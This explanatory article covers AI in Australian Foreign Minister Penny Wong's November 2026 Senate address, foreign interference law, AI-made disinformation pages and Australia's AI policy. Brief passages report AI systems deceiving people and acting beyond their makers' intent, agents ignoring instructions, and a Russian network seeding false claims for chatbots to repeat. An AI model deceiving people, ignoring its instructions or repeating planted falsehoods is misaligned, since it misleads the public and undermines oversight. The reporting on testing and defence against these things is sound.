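# Artificial intelligence in Penny Wong's foreign policy address of November 2026

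## Australia's foreign policy and who deals with AI in its government

On 24 November 2026, Australia's Foreign Minister, Penny Wong, gave a 35-minute speech to the Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, on how the government sees the world and how it plans to respond. She described six shifts reshaping the international system and placed artificial intelligence (AI) at the centre of the fifth. She said AI is making foreign interference "faster, cheaper, and harder to recognise" (Information Age, *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*, 2026). Australia intends to help set the international terms for the technology.

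### Penny Wong and the ministerial statement

Wong has been Foreign Minister since May 2022, when the centre-left Labor Party won office under Anthony Albanese. She also leads the government in the Senate. Her family moved from Sabah, in Malaysian Borneo, to Adelaide in 1976. She studied law and arts, worked for the furniture workers' union, advised the New South Wales government and practised as a barrister before winning a Senate seat in 2001, according to *Penny Wong*, a short biography from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney foreign policy think tank. In the Labor governments of 2007 to 2013 she was minister for climate change and then for finance. She later spent six years in opposition as Labor's foreign affairs spokesperson.

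A ministerial statement is a prepared speech in which a minister tells a house of parliament the government's policy on a subject. Other senators can reply to it and debate it, but it does not change the law, release money or give any official a new power. Changing the law requires a bill, which both houses must pass and the Governor-General must sign. Wong's announcement on 24 November that Australia would help shape the rules for AI therefore did not change the legal duties of AI companies operating in the country.

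The statement still counts as a signal, because a foreign minister speaks for the whole cabinet. Her department takes its priorities from such statements, and foreign embassies in Canberra report them to their own governments. The government also made sure people would notice the part about technology. Reuters' *Australia to treat AI as key foreign policy challenge* (2026) quoted the address a day before Wong delivered it.

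Earlier governments made declarations of this kind in White Papers, long official documents that departments spend months drafting. The Lowy Institute's *Penny Wong and the unlamented death of the foreign policy White Paper* described the address as "White Paper-lite" and welcomed the change. The first foreign policy White Paper, in 1997, tried to look fifteen years ahead, but the Asian financial crisis quickly overtook it. The commentary dismissed the 2003 edition as largely a justification for the invasion of Iraq, which began a month after it came out, and doubted that any official had recently consulted the 2017 edition. Labor's own attempt, a 2012 paper on Asia, ran to 320 pages. A speech is shorter, and a minister can update it in her next one, but a successor can also drop its promises more quietly than those that several departments have drafted and published.

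### An American ally with a Chinese customer

Australia relies on the United States for its security. Under the ANZUS Treaty of 1951, each country agrees to act against a common danger if the other comes under armed attack in the Pacific. Australia is also to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a 2021 agreement with the United States and Britain. In *The Hawke Lecture* (2024), a speech in Adelaide in honour of the former Labor prime minister Bob Hawke, Wong called the alliance with the United States Australia's most important strategic relationship and said America was critical to balancing the region.

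Australia relies on China for income. China buys roughly a third of the goods Australia exports, especially iron ore. Beijing used that dependence in 2020, when it put duties or unofficial bans on Australian barley, wine, coal, beef, lobster and other goods after Australia called for an international inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. The Albanese government spent much of its first term getting these barriers removed. It talked to Beijing directly and had leverage from the World Trade Organization cases its predecessor had opened over barley and wine. It suspended those cases when China agreed to review the duties. In December 2024, Wong said that China had agreed to lift all the barriers, which affected exports worth 20 billion Australian dollars. She then argued for international rules, which countries that are not superpowers need more than superpowers do.

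The United States, Australia's main ally, and China, its biggest export customer, are rivals. They also build nearly all of the most capable AI models, which is a large part of why an Australian foreign minister has to think about AI.

Since 2022 the government has responded by looking for more partners. In her first year Wong visited Japan twice, India, and every member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations except Myanmar. Treaties with Pacific neighbours followed. Tuvalu's treaty gives its people a way to move to Australia as the sea rises and promises that the state will keep its sovereignty. Another treaty guarantees Nauru a bank. The government then turned to larger countries. Wong's *DFAT Estimates Opening Statement* (2025), which she read to a Senate committee that December, records the conclusion of negotiations on a security treaty with Indonesia and the first joint meeting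 of the Australian, Indonesian and Papua New Guinean defence ministers. Australia already had a defence treaty with Papua New Guinea, and in August 2026 Wong brought two agreements with Fiji to parliament.

It is debatable how far this has changed Australia's basic position. The Lowy Institute's *Hug and hope is still Australia's alliance mantra*, published eight days after the address, argued that Wong had promised a transformed foreign policy but mostly restated the old assumption that the United States would carry the load. The criticism is right on one point, since none of the new treaty partners could replace the American navy. But Wong had never offered them as a replacement. In 2024 she argued that Australia needed "more relationships, not fewer", with the American one still at the centre.

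### Region, relationships, rules and resilience

The Australian government sums up its foreign policy in a short list of priorities, which has changed since 2024. As late as April 2024, Wong was speaking of "alliance, region and rules". Open Forum's *From three strands to four Rs* traces that list to Allan Gyngell, a former intelligence chief and historian of Australian foreign policy, who had himself warned that it would need rethinking in a world where the biggest powers were behaving erratically. In the Hawke Lecture eight months later, Wong listed relationships, region and rules, with the alliance now included as the most important relationship. She added a fourth term in November 2025, using "region, relationships, rules and resilience" in a television interview and building a speech around it the next evening. That speech, the Australian Foreign Minister's *AIIA Gala Dinner Keynote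 Address* (2025), presented the first three as the priorities of the past three years and resilience as the one that was becoming more critical.

Of the first three terms, "region" means Southeast Asia and the Pacific, where Wong thinks Australian diplomacy can achieve the most. "Relationships" covers the alliance and every other partnership. "Rules" means international law and the institutions that apply it, from the law of the sea to the trade cases over barley and wine.

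Resilience is vaguer, and it matters most for AI. Wong told the Senate committee in December 2025 that strength and cohesion at home make Australia harder to coerce. That includes public trust as well as the economy, since a country with many customers is harder to punish. In July 2026, an audience member in Manila asked her what Australia could teach the Philippines about foreign interference. The Australian Foreign Minister's *Q&A* records that she replied by going through the four Rs and explaining why she had added resilience. A technology that helps outsiders deceive voters already fits under resilience, and an international agreement on AI would fit under "rules".

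Wong gave AI little attention in her general accounts of the world before November 2026. Her Hawke Lecture left AI out of a long list of dangers: climate change, disrupted trade, great-power rivalry, more than 117 million people driven from their homes, nuclear proliferation, and more conflict than at any time since the Second World War. In the same lecture she worried at length about Australians turning on one another in echo chambers, which she blamed on politicians and activists at home who profit from outrage. A year later, in her statement to the Senate committee, she named "technological disruption" beside geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty as a strain on the country's resilience, then discussed treaties and regional diplomacy without mentioning AI.

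Similarly, none of the hundred or so speeches listed in the Australian Foreign Minister's *Speeches* between May 2022 and September 2026 has AI in its title. Titles are weak evidence, though, because Wong's September 2025 statement to the United Nations Security Council was part of a debate on AI but is listed only as a statement to an open debate. She had therefore addressed AI as a separate subject before she included it in her broader account of foreign policy.

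Other ministers had taken the lead on AI at home. Prime Minister Albanese gave a speech on AI, *AI in Australia's interests*, at the University of Sydney in July 2026, and Ayres, the industry minister, spoke for the government on AI and the national interest in his *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*. The foreign affairs and industry departments were both partners in a meeting on AI in Canberra in May 2026. The United States Studies Centre's *Shaping the future of AI* sets out the meeting's themes. Diplomats call this kind of meeting "track 1.5" because officials and outside experts attend together, without formal negotiations.

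### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. An example is the newest model behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. A program trained to find fractures in X-rays is also AI, but it is not frontier AI because it does one job and many firms could make it. A model that counted as frontier AI last year may be ordinary now.

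An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing websites and running software. If a researcher asks how many hip replacements Queensland's hospitals performed last year, a plain chatbot writes a reply, while an agent may search a government statistics site, download a table, and write and run a short program to add up the columns. The agent is acting on other people's computers, and if it accesses something without permission, somebody has to work out who is responsible.

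A middle power is a state with less influence than a great power but enough to affect outcomes, especially when it acts with others. Indonesia and Australia, which is among the world's twenty largest economies, are both middle powers. Australian Foreign Minister Penny Wong counted the Philippines as one too in her *De La Salle University Foreign Policy Address*, given in Manila in July 2026. She argued that rules give such countries more choices and more freedom to act.

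Wong's work on protecting aid workers shows how a middle power can pursue an international rule. After an Israeli strike killed the Australian aid worker Zomi Frankcom and her colleagues in Gaza in 2024, Wong gathered a group of influential countries at the United Nations to draft a declaration on protecting humanitarian staff. Governments signed it in September 2025, and the signatories held their first meeting a year later. Australia could not compel anyone to join, but it could choose the subject, call the meeting and persist. The declaration puts political pressure on states but lacks the force of a treaty.

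Foreign interference is covert, deceptive or coercive activity for a foreign power that harms Australia's interests. An ambassador who writes a newspaper article under her own name urging Australians to oppose a defence agreement is practising diplomacy, even if the article is unwelcome. It would be interference for her embassy to secretly pay a local editor to print the same article as his own opinion, because readers would not know whose it was. Anything that makes it easier to hide an author therefore makes interference easier.

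### Who does what

Responsibility for AI in the Australian government is spread across several bodies:

- The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade runs the embassies and negotiates treaties, so an international agreement on AI would be its work.
- The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), under its director-general, Mike Burgess, is the domestic intelligence agency and investigates espionage and foreign interference.
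- The Minister for Home Affairs, Tony Burke, is in charge of domestic security policy and is also the minister for cyber security.
- The eSafety Commissioner regulates online safety and can order companies to remove certain kinds of harmful material.
- The Office of AI coordinates AI policy across the government.
- The AI Safety Institute, which sits in the industry department, is to test AI models.

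The division follows older lines between diplomacy, security and industry, but a single AI issue can involve all three. Burke and Burgess have both raised the concern that foreign states could use data centres in Australia for interference, as Information Age noted in its report of the address. The industry minister might welcome a data centre as an investment, and its owner may well come from an allied country whose government the foreign minister has to deal with.

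None of these bodies has a general power to make a frontier AI company submit its models to independent safety evaluation. In November 2026 the government announced that it would create a regulator to enforce such a duty, along with a duty to report breaches. *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions "significant penalties" for companies that fail to comply. Parliament has not yet passed the law needed to set up the regulator, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

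## Foreign interference in Australia and the laws against it, 2017 to 2026

Foreign interference became a leading political issue in Australia in 2017, largely because of Labor senator Sam Dastyari. In 2016, Dastyari had stood beside Huang Xiangmo, a Chinese property developer and political donor, and contradicted Labor policy by telling Chinese-language media that Australia should stay out of the South China Sea dispute. One of Huang's companies had also paid a legal bill for Dastyari. In November 2017, newspapers reported that Dastyari had warned Huang that Australian agencies were probably tapping his phone. Two weeks later, Dastyari announced that he would leave parliament.

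Existing law covered spies who stole secrets, but it largely did not cover foreign governments that secretly cultivated politicians. In December 2017, Malcolm Turnbull's conservative government introduced bills to change that. Parliament passed them in June 2018 with the support of Labor, whose foreign affairs spokesperson was then Wong.

### The offence, the register and the first cases

To convict someone of intentional foreign interference, prosecutors have to prove that:

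- the accused acted for or with a foreign principal, such as a foreign government or political party, or under its direction, funding or supervision;
- the accused meant to influence Australian politics or government, affect how people use their democratic rights, help a foreign intelligence service or harm national security;
- some part of the conduct was covert or deceptive, or involved a threat of serious harm or a demand with menaces.

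The maximum penalty for foreign interference is 20 years in prison, or 15 if the accused was only reckless about the effects. Preparing for interference carries up to 10 years. Someone who lies to the Australian public from abroad can be convicted only if they were working for or with a foreign power, and police must identify that power.

A second law set up the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, a public register. People who lobby, publish political material or spend money to influence Australian politics for a foreign government or political organisation must register, and can then continue openly. Someone who knowingly fails to register can go to prison for up to five years. However, the scheme relies on people to report themselves, and those with something to hide have the least reason to do so. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the scheme in 2024 found significant flaws.

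By August 2025 police had charged three people with foreign interference offences, and prosecutors had won one conviction, against Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne businessman and former Liberal Party candidate. During the pandemic Duong had raised 37,450 Australian dollars for a hospital and arranged for a federal minister to attend the handover. The donation was legal, but prosecutors argued that Duong was cultivating the minister to influence him later for the Chinese Communist Party. In December 2023 a jury found Duong guilty of preparing for foreign interference. The court sentenced him to two years and nine months in prison, with release after one year.

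The other two cases also concerned China. Police accused Alexander Csergo, a businessman who had lived in Shanghai, of selling reports to two people they believed were Chinese intelligence officers. He denied committing a crime. Police also accused a Chinese woman in Canberra of secretly gathering information on a Buddhist group for a Chinese police bureau. None of the three cases was about online disinformation, so the courts have had little chance to say how the offence applies to it.

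### What ASIO has reported

In his annual public threat assessment in February 2025, ASIO head Mike Burgess said that espionage and foreign interference were already at extreme levels and would intensify. He said at least three countries had plotted to physically harm people living in Australia. In July he added that ASIO had disrupted 24 major cases of espionage and interference in three years, more than in the previous eight years combined. He also estimated that espionage had cost Australia 12.5 billion dollars in one financial year. That estimate includes stolen business secrets, so it is a poor measure of attempts to sway voters.

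Burgess often does not name the countries involved, but in 2025 he named several. In August ASIO concluded that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had directed at least two antisemitic arson attacks, on a kosher restaurant in Sydney and a synagogue in Melbourne, and the government expelled Iran's ambassador. In November Burgess said ASIO had found links between pro-Russian influencers in Australia and an overseas media organisation that Russian intelligence almost certainly directed. The influencers hid the connection while posting inflammatory commentary on anti-immigration protests and pro-Palestinian marches.

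A week later he spoke about Chinese hackers, warning that China could carry out high-impact sabotage on critical infrastructure. The presenters put this warning to Wong in her *Interview with Sunrise, Channel Seven* (2025). Such sabotage is part of the same contest between states as covert influence on opinion, but it is a different problem, and Australia deals with it mainly through cyber security.

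Burgess's statements on AI in 2025 were mostly forecasts. He expected AI and growing stores of personal data to help foreign intelligence services, and warned that AI could make disinformation much worse. Wong went further in the address. According to Information Age, she told the Senate that technology was "already changing" how foreign actors can interfere in Australian society. The cases ASIO has described in most detail only weakly support her claim, because they depended on people: arsonists, influencers and informants. Better evidence comes from journalists and researchers who have studied what foreigners post online.

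### Russian and Chinese operations online

The clearest Russian example is a website called Pravda Australia, which reposted material in bulk from Russian state media and from channels on the messaging service Telegram. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national broadcaster, reported on it around the time of the May 2025 election. The site belongs to a group of websites that the French government's disinformation agency traced in 2024 to a company in Crimea, which Russia occupies.

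Few Australians read the site. Researchers suspected that its operators were targeting chatbots, which learn from web pages and search them for answers. A claim repeated on enough pages may therefore turn up in a chatbot's reply. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots for the ABC, and about one answer in six repeated a false claim from the network. The test used claims the network was known to have spread, so ordinary users would come across them less often. There is also no proof that AI wrote any of the site's material, since a simple program could have copied the posts from elsewhere.

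The main Chinese example is a network that researchers call Spamouflage. In August 2023 Meta removed more than 7,700 of the network's Facebook accounts and linked them to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Its targets included Australia, Taiwan, the United States, Britain and Japan. The accounts praised China and attacked its critics, but Meta found little sign that real people paid attention. Meta based its case on the accounts' behaviour and the links between them, and the case did not depend on AI.

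A few months later the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, described at least 30 YouTube channels that used AI-generated voices to praise China and criticise the United States. Their videos had drawn nearly 120 million views. The use of AI was well established, but the institute could not prove who ran the channels, which addressed English speakers in general. So the evidence of state involvement is strongest for operations where AI played little part or its role was uncertain.

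### Facebook pages run from Vietnam and Sri Lanka

The best-documented foreign operations of 2026 look commercial, and they are probably the ones Wong had in mind. Reuters reported that she would cite recent foreign disinformation operations in the address, but neither Reuters nor Information Age named them. The closest match is a network of hundreds of Facebook pages that impersonated Australian politicians with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of real people. The ABC reported on 9 September that Australian researchers had uncovered the network.

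According to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile influence peddling, slopaganda style*, the researchers linked the network to an influencer business in Sri Lanka, and 10 per cent of the pages were earning money through Facebook. The network's timing and subject suggest that Wong meant this network. If she did, her example was foreign, deceptive and made with AI, but nobody has publicly shown that a government was behind it.

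Similar pages had been active for months. In February a Facebook page called Inside Australia was showing videos of AI-generated young women at protests, speaking angrily against immigration. Some of the videos had more than a million views. Dirga (2026), in *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage*, pointed to unnatural mouth movements and garbled text in them. The page's operators were in Sri Lanka. ISD's *Hate for profit* (2026) identified a commercial network, also in Sri Lanka, that was making money from anti-migrant posts aimed at the United Kingdom.

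In March an ABC team counted about 370 images of Australian politicians, some of them AI-generated fakes, that 14 foreign-run accounts had posted in a single week. RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026) noted that more than half showed Pauline Hanson, the leader of the anti-immigration party One Nation. Hanson divides Australians, so posts about her draw comments from both admirers and opponents, which suits someone who is paid for attention.

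Other pages send readers to websites full of advertisements. The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) described pages managed from Vietnam that did this with AI-generated articles, including anti-transgender tales about Olympic swimmers and made-up remarks by right-wing politicians. Some pages copy the look of real news outlets, and one used the name of *The Australian*, a national newspaper. *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies*, by AAP FactCheck, the fact-checking arm of the news agency Australian Associated Press, found that such pages were publishing AI-generated political stories several times a day and trying to mislead hundreds of thousands of people.

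Wong is a regular target. One post claimed that Barnaby Joyce, a One Nation member of parliament, had introduced a bill to restrict the right of overseas-born Australians to sit in parliament, and it targeted Wong, who was born in Malaysia. AAP FactCheck's *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* established that there was no such bill. The pages that ran the story also used AI-generated images. Another of their posts, claiming that Hanson had demanded the repayment of 75 million dollars, drew more than 600 comments, including one from a reader who thanked Hanson for exposing the culprit.

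AI's role is less certain in the case of 365 Daily News, a page that began posting about Australian politics in August 2026. In September it reported that Hanson had questioned Wong at a Senate committee hearing over an 82-million-dollar funding scandal in Wong's department. There were no such hearings that month. Elmas, in *Foreign disinformation network targets Australians with fake breaking news*, found near-identical posts on a string of other foreign-run pages. Many people who shared the story seemed to believe it, including one who wrote, "More Labor corruption!" Indonesian users often copied the network's text to earn money from the traffic. Either a chatbot or a person with a template could have written the posts in seconds, and the posts themselves do not show which did.

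Exposure did not stop these operations. In September, pages run from Vietnam and the Philippines invented a television interview in which Senator Fatima Payman called the presenter a racist (Elmas, *Foreign disinformation pages target Australian senator*). Four weeks before the address, foreign-run pages were spreading a false story that Hanson was seriously ill (Elmas, *Foreign disinformation operators fake Pauline Hanson health scare*).

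Fact-checkers often locate these pages using the "transparency" details Facebook publishes for each page, which include the countries its managers work from. For 365 Daily News, Facebook listed Vietnam. An intelligence service would take more trouble to hide its location, so this method finds commercial operators first and may overstate their share of the problem. It also does not always reveal a location. In September, Summers exposed AI-made videos of people protesting against benefit fraud, halal meat and sharia law in *AI-generated protesters passed off as real Australians*, and attributed them only to spam accounts.

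The pages' reach is also hard to judge. A million views may include many from people outside Australia, and others from people who scrolled past or laughed. No one has measured whether the pages changed any votes or opinions.

The pages are harmful even if the motive is profit, because they tell Australians lies about their politicians, and a government could hire the same businesses or copy their methods. The Lowy Institute warned that hostile states could hide propaganda among commercial material of this kind, and the federal police likewise expect AI to blur the line between state-sponsored and criminal activity, as Information Age reported. For now, the pages show that foreigners can use AI to deceive Australians cheaply, but not that foreign governments are doing so on the same scale.

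### The 2025 federal election

The Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal elections, works with security agencies, police and other departments in the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce. After the 2022 election, the taskforce reported that it had found no interference that compromised the delivery of the vote and would undermine confidence in the result. That is a high threshold for interference to meet, because an operation could mislead thousands of voters without affecting the delivery of an election.

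During the 2025 campaign, a Chinese community association reportedly encouraged its members to volunteer for two candidates in Melbourne, and the commission referred the reports to the taskforce. Volunteering is legal and common, and it would be interference only if a foreign government was secretly organising it. There is no public finding that foreign interference changed the outcome of the election. Labor won 94 of the 150 seats in the lower house, so a covert campaign would have had to shift a great many votes to change the result.

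The fullest evidence on what voters saw online comes from university researchers who collected advertisements from voters' phones. Professor Daniel Angus of QUT, a university in Brisbane, led the work, which reported misleading claims and covert campaigning across social media (QUT, 2026). The Point (2026) reported that paid content made up only 3 per cent of the advertisements participants received, because advertisers preferred targeted posts that looked like the work of ordinary users and were harder to trace. The researchers also found scams and impersonation, which raised concerns about the growing use of AI and deepfake-style content, according to ADM+S's *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media*.

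Australian companies and lobby groups can use such posts to hide their involvement as easily as a foreign state can, so the study is not evidence of foreign interference. But it suggests that an influence operation would have been hard to spot in 2025, because voters who cannot tell which Australian paid for a message are unlikely to notice if a foreigner paid for it.

### What the law does not reach

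The false story about Wong and the $82 million shows how little Australian law can do about most of this material. To prosecute its author for foreign interference, police would have to identify the person and prove that they were working for or with a foreign principal. If the author only wanted advertising money, there was no foreign principal and no offence. The offence can apply to some conduct outside Australia, but a charge achieves little if the suspect stays in a country that will not extradite them. The register of foreign influence does not help either, because an anonymous author would not register.

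Federal electoral law prohibits misleading people about how to cast a vote, for example by giving the wrong polling date, but does not generally prohibit lies about a politician or a policy. The federal deepfake offence created in 2024 covers sexual material, and the eSafety Commissioner's removal powers do not cover political falsehoods in general.

The government tried to close part of this gap by regulating the platforms, which are easier to find than the people who write the posts. A 2024 bill would have let the media regulator make companies such as Meta show how they were dealing with misinformation and disinformation, with large fines for those that failed. The opposition said the bill threatened free speech, and the Greens and several independent senators also refused to support it. The government withdrew it that November.

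## How AI entered Australian policy, 2023 to August 2026

When the government withdrew the misinformation bill in November 2024, it was also considering a law covering companies that build and use AI. It dropped that law a year later, before it reached parliament, in favour of a plan centred on investment. By mid-2026 the government was again promising binding rules, though on different subjects.

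### Ten guardrails, 2023 to 2024

A conservative government published Australia's first national guidance on AI in 2019, a set of eight voluntary ethics principles. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, the Labor government asked the public whether voluntary principles were enough. Most respondents thought they were not, at least where AI could do serious harm. In January 2024 the government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies would not prevent harm.

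Ed Husic, then the industry minister, released a proposal for binding rules that September. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) set out ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. The high-risk category would include software that decides which job applicants are suitable but not software that plans parcel deliveries. Because nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, the department also wanted the guardrails to cover every such model, which would have included all frontier AI.

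Under the proposal, a company like OpenAI would have had to:

- test its models before release, including by deliberately trying to bring out dangerous capabilities, and keep monitoring them afterwards;
- make it possible for people to oversee a system and intervene;
- tell users when they were dealing with AI or with material it had generated;
- keep records that outsiders could check, and certify that it had complied.

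Husic's reason was that people wanted "protections in place if things go off the rails", as quoted in the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI*. The department also had an economic reason, since it thought low public trust was slowing the use of AI. It wanted to put duties on developers because a business that uses someone else's model often lacks the information to find the model's flaws, let alone fix them.

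The department's proposal gave three options for putting the rules into law: amending existing laws one by one, passing a framework law for the others to draw on, or passing a single AI Act. It did not settle who would enforce them. In the meantime, the department published a voluntary standard with similar content. The public had four weeks to comment on the proposal, and *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) counted 275 published submissions by mid-October.

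Events abroad then weakened the case. The department had wanted Australia's rules to match those of other countries so that companies would not face different rules in each one. It had drawn heavily on the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill. In January 2025 the Canadian bill lapsed, and Donald Trump revoked the American executive order that the department had cited as another example. At home, Husic lost his ministry after the May 2025 election because of a deal between Labor factions, and Tim Ayres took over the portfolio.

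### The National AI Plan

By August 2025 the government was preoccupied with productivity. That month the Productivity Commission, its independent economic adviser, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until reviews had shown where existing law fell short. It estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

On 2 December 2025, Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). Its three goals are to capture the opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe.

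The first goal is mostly about investment. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than 100 billion dollars. That figure is uncertain because one project on the department's list, Firmus's Southgate, starts at 4.5 billion and reaches 73.3 billion only if the company builds all of it. The plan also brings together more than 460 million dollars for AI research, training and business support, but the government had already committed this money or made it available.

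The second goal is to spread the benefits of AI. Only 29 per cent of organisations in regional Australia were adopting AI, compared with 40 per cent in the cities. The government promised help for small firms, training for workers and better public services. Ayres and Charlton wrote that AI should enable workers' talents and not replace them.

For safety, the third goal, the government chose to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*, a law firm's guide for clients, explained that this meant there would be no AI Act and the government would not impose the 2024 guardrails. Neither the ministers' foreword nor the chapter on safety mentions the guardrails. The voluntary guidance had also become simpler, with six recommended practices in place of ten guardrails. However, the government promised in the safety chapter, published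 separately as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

### Existing laws or new ones

The ministers relied on the fact that most Australian law applies regardless of the technology involved. A shop that misleads a customer breaks consumer law whether a salesperson or a chatbot made the false claim. Regulators already know their sectors and can act without waiting for parliament to define AI. A Treasury review had found that Australians had the same consumer protections for AI products as for ordinary ones.

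*Australia's AI Plan*, by the law firm Mallesons, noted that the "light touch" would reduce companies' compliance burden. Several technology suppliers and industry bodies welcomed the National AI Plan, according to techpartner.news' *National AI Plan introduced by govt, industry supportive of roadmap*.

Researchers objected that the government had already contradicted its own argument in 2024, when the industry department called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The ADM+S Centre's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, by academics who study automated decisions, argued that existing laws were still difficult to apply. Scimex, a website that collects scientists' reactions to the news, carried a complaint that safety came last, as actions seven to nine of nine. The writer feared that global technology companies would conclude that profit could come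 before Australians' safety.

The University of Melbourne's *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* also questioned whether AI would raise productivity at every business that adopted it. In parliament, Greens senator David Shoebridge dismissed the reliance on existing laws as "glib assurances", according to the Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*.

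Unions were more hopeful, because they expected the new institute to act partly as a regulator. Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions told Cyber Daily that it should be able to hold developers, often based overseas, accountable to Australian law. He also wanted workers to share in the gains, and argued that too many people had already lost their livelihoods because of the rapid development of AI.

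The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. Existing law works fairly well for familiar harms such as false advertising, where there is a victim and an Australian business to sue or fine, but badly for a model that can help someone break into a computer network or an agent that ignores its instructions. Courts can deal with the damage afterwards, but the best time to find such faults is before release, when only the developer is in a position to find them. The guardrails would have required developers to look for these faults.

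### The AI Safety Institute

The government had announced the AI Safety Institute in late November 2025, a week before the plan. It set aside 29.9 million dollars for the institute, according to SBS's *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. The institute is to study AI models, including what they can do and how their training might make them dangerous. It is also to track the harm AI does once people are using it, and pass what it learns to ministers and regulators.

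Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported at the time that the institute would "ensure" companies complied with Australian law. The plan gave the institute the smaller role of supporting the regulators who enforce that law.

The institute was also slow to start. In an internal paper that it later released, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) had promised in-house testing of frontier AI by 30 April 2026. ABC News (2026) reported that in May a spokesperson would say only that the institute would be "operational soon". By then its British counterpart had published an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic had kept from general release because of the danger. Also in May, Australia and Britain signed an agreement to share information on AI risks and do joint research on testing.

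In July, Charlton told a forum at the University of Sydney that the institute was "up and running" and already testing the most powerful models. He argued that AI systems were already deceiving people and doing things their makers had not intended, and that governments should deal with such behaviour while it was still confined to the laboratory. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall 2026) welcomed the change of tone but called for more ambition.

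The institute's access to AI models depends on the goodwill of the companies that make them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science* describes memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies. Such agreements are usually not legally binding, so a company could refuse to hand over a model. Voluntary testing works least well with the companies that have the most to hide, but it is still useful because a developer may want to know about a flaw before its customers do.

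### Albanese takes charge

The industry ministers mostly handled AI policy until July 2026. Albanese took it over on 15 July, when he announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in a speech at the University of Sydney and promised to bring a bill to parliament early in 2027.

Most of the detail concerned data centres. The government had published expectations for large centres in March, and Albanese now wanted to make them compulsory. Operators would have to pay for new power supply and their full connection costs, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and keep their water use down. Governments would also set rules on where operators could build. The other firm promise was to artists, writers and journalists, who would keep control over whether AI companies could train on their work and at what price.

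Albanese argued that Australia could set terms because AI needs land, energy and computing power, and that it had to do so before the companies had built what they wanted. He offered the social media age limit as proof that other countries would follow Australia's lead. The argument about land is sound for data centres, which cannot move once built, but much weaker for AI models, because a company can train one in Texas and sell it to Australians over the internet without using any land in Australia.

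In the speech, Albanese said almost nothing about that second problem. He did not mention the AI Safety Institute or propose that developers test their models before release. He said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk, because that might drive investment away.

On the same day, Albanese set up the Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the design of the standards and bring together work that ministers had been doing issue by issue. He compared this with how earlier governments had handled civil aviation and genetics. Australia now has a regulator in each of those fields with powers to license and punish, whereas the Office of AI's job was to coordinate the work of others.

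Six weeks later, the political journalist Karen Middleton described the thinking behind all this in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026). She wrote that the government's public position had swung in two years from notably cautious to "forward leaning". Some in the Labor Party wanted as little regulation as possible and legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies, while others would have preferred to shut the technology away. State governments were competing for investment and technology firms were complaining of incoherence. Albanese stepped in just before the party's national conference.

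The government's own experience with AI had moved it in the same direction. It had tried to stop public servants from using personal AI accounts for work and found it could not. A year later, every department had a chief AI officer and "champions" to promote the technology.

Charlton denied that the government had ever had to choose between safety and opportunity. He told Middleton that it would "succeed in both or succeed in neither", because people will not use AI they do not trust. Husic's department had made much the same argument in 2024 for the guardrails that the government later dropped. The need for trust therefore does not determine how strict the rules should be, since it can be used to justify a testing duty as easily as a voluntary code.

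### AI in Australian diplomacy

Albanese listed many ministers with work to do on AI, from climate change to education, but not Wong. He said state actors were already using AI for propaganda and for disinformation aimed at democracies, a theme Wong later took up. But he gave that problem to the defence and home affairs ministers, working with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

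Wong's department had still been involved. The National AI Plan made it and the industry department responsible for writing a strategy for Australia's international work on AI. In May 2026, the two departments held a dialogue with the United States Studies Centre about Australia's role in AI and its influence in the region.

Australia had taken part in AI summits since the first, in November 2023, when it joined the European Union and 27 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration affirmed that AI should be safe and centred on people. Later summits were held in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* called the summits' communiqués valuable but noted that they are not binding. It proposed putting AI rules into regional trade agreements instead, so that a country that broke them would risk losing market access.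 Australia's digital trade agreement with Singapore already has binding terms on data flows, but treats AI only as a subject for cooperation.

A network of government testing bodies has done the more practical work. Australia was a founding member in November 2024, a year before it announced its own institute. Members test models together, and Australian researchers have helped examine how models perform in different languages and whether agents leak data or assist fraud. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a release by six ministers including Rowland and Wells, calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

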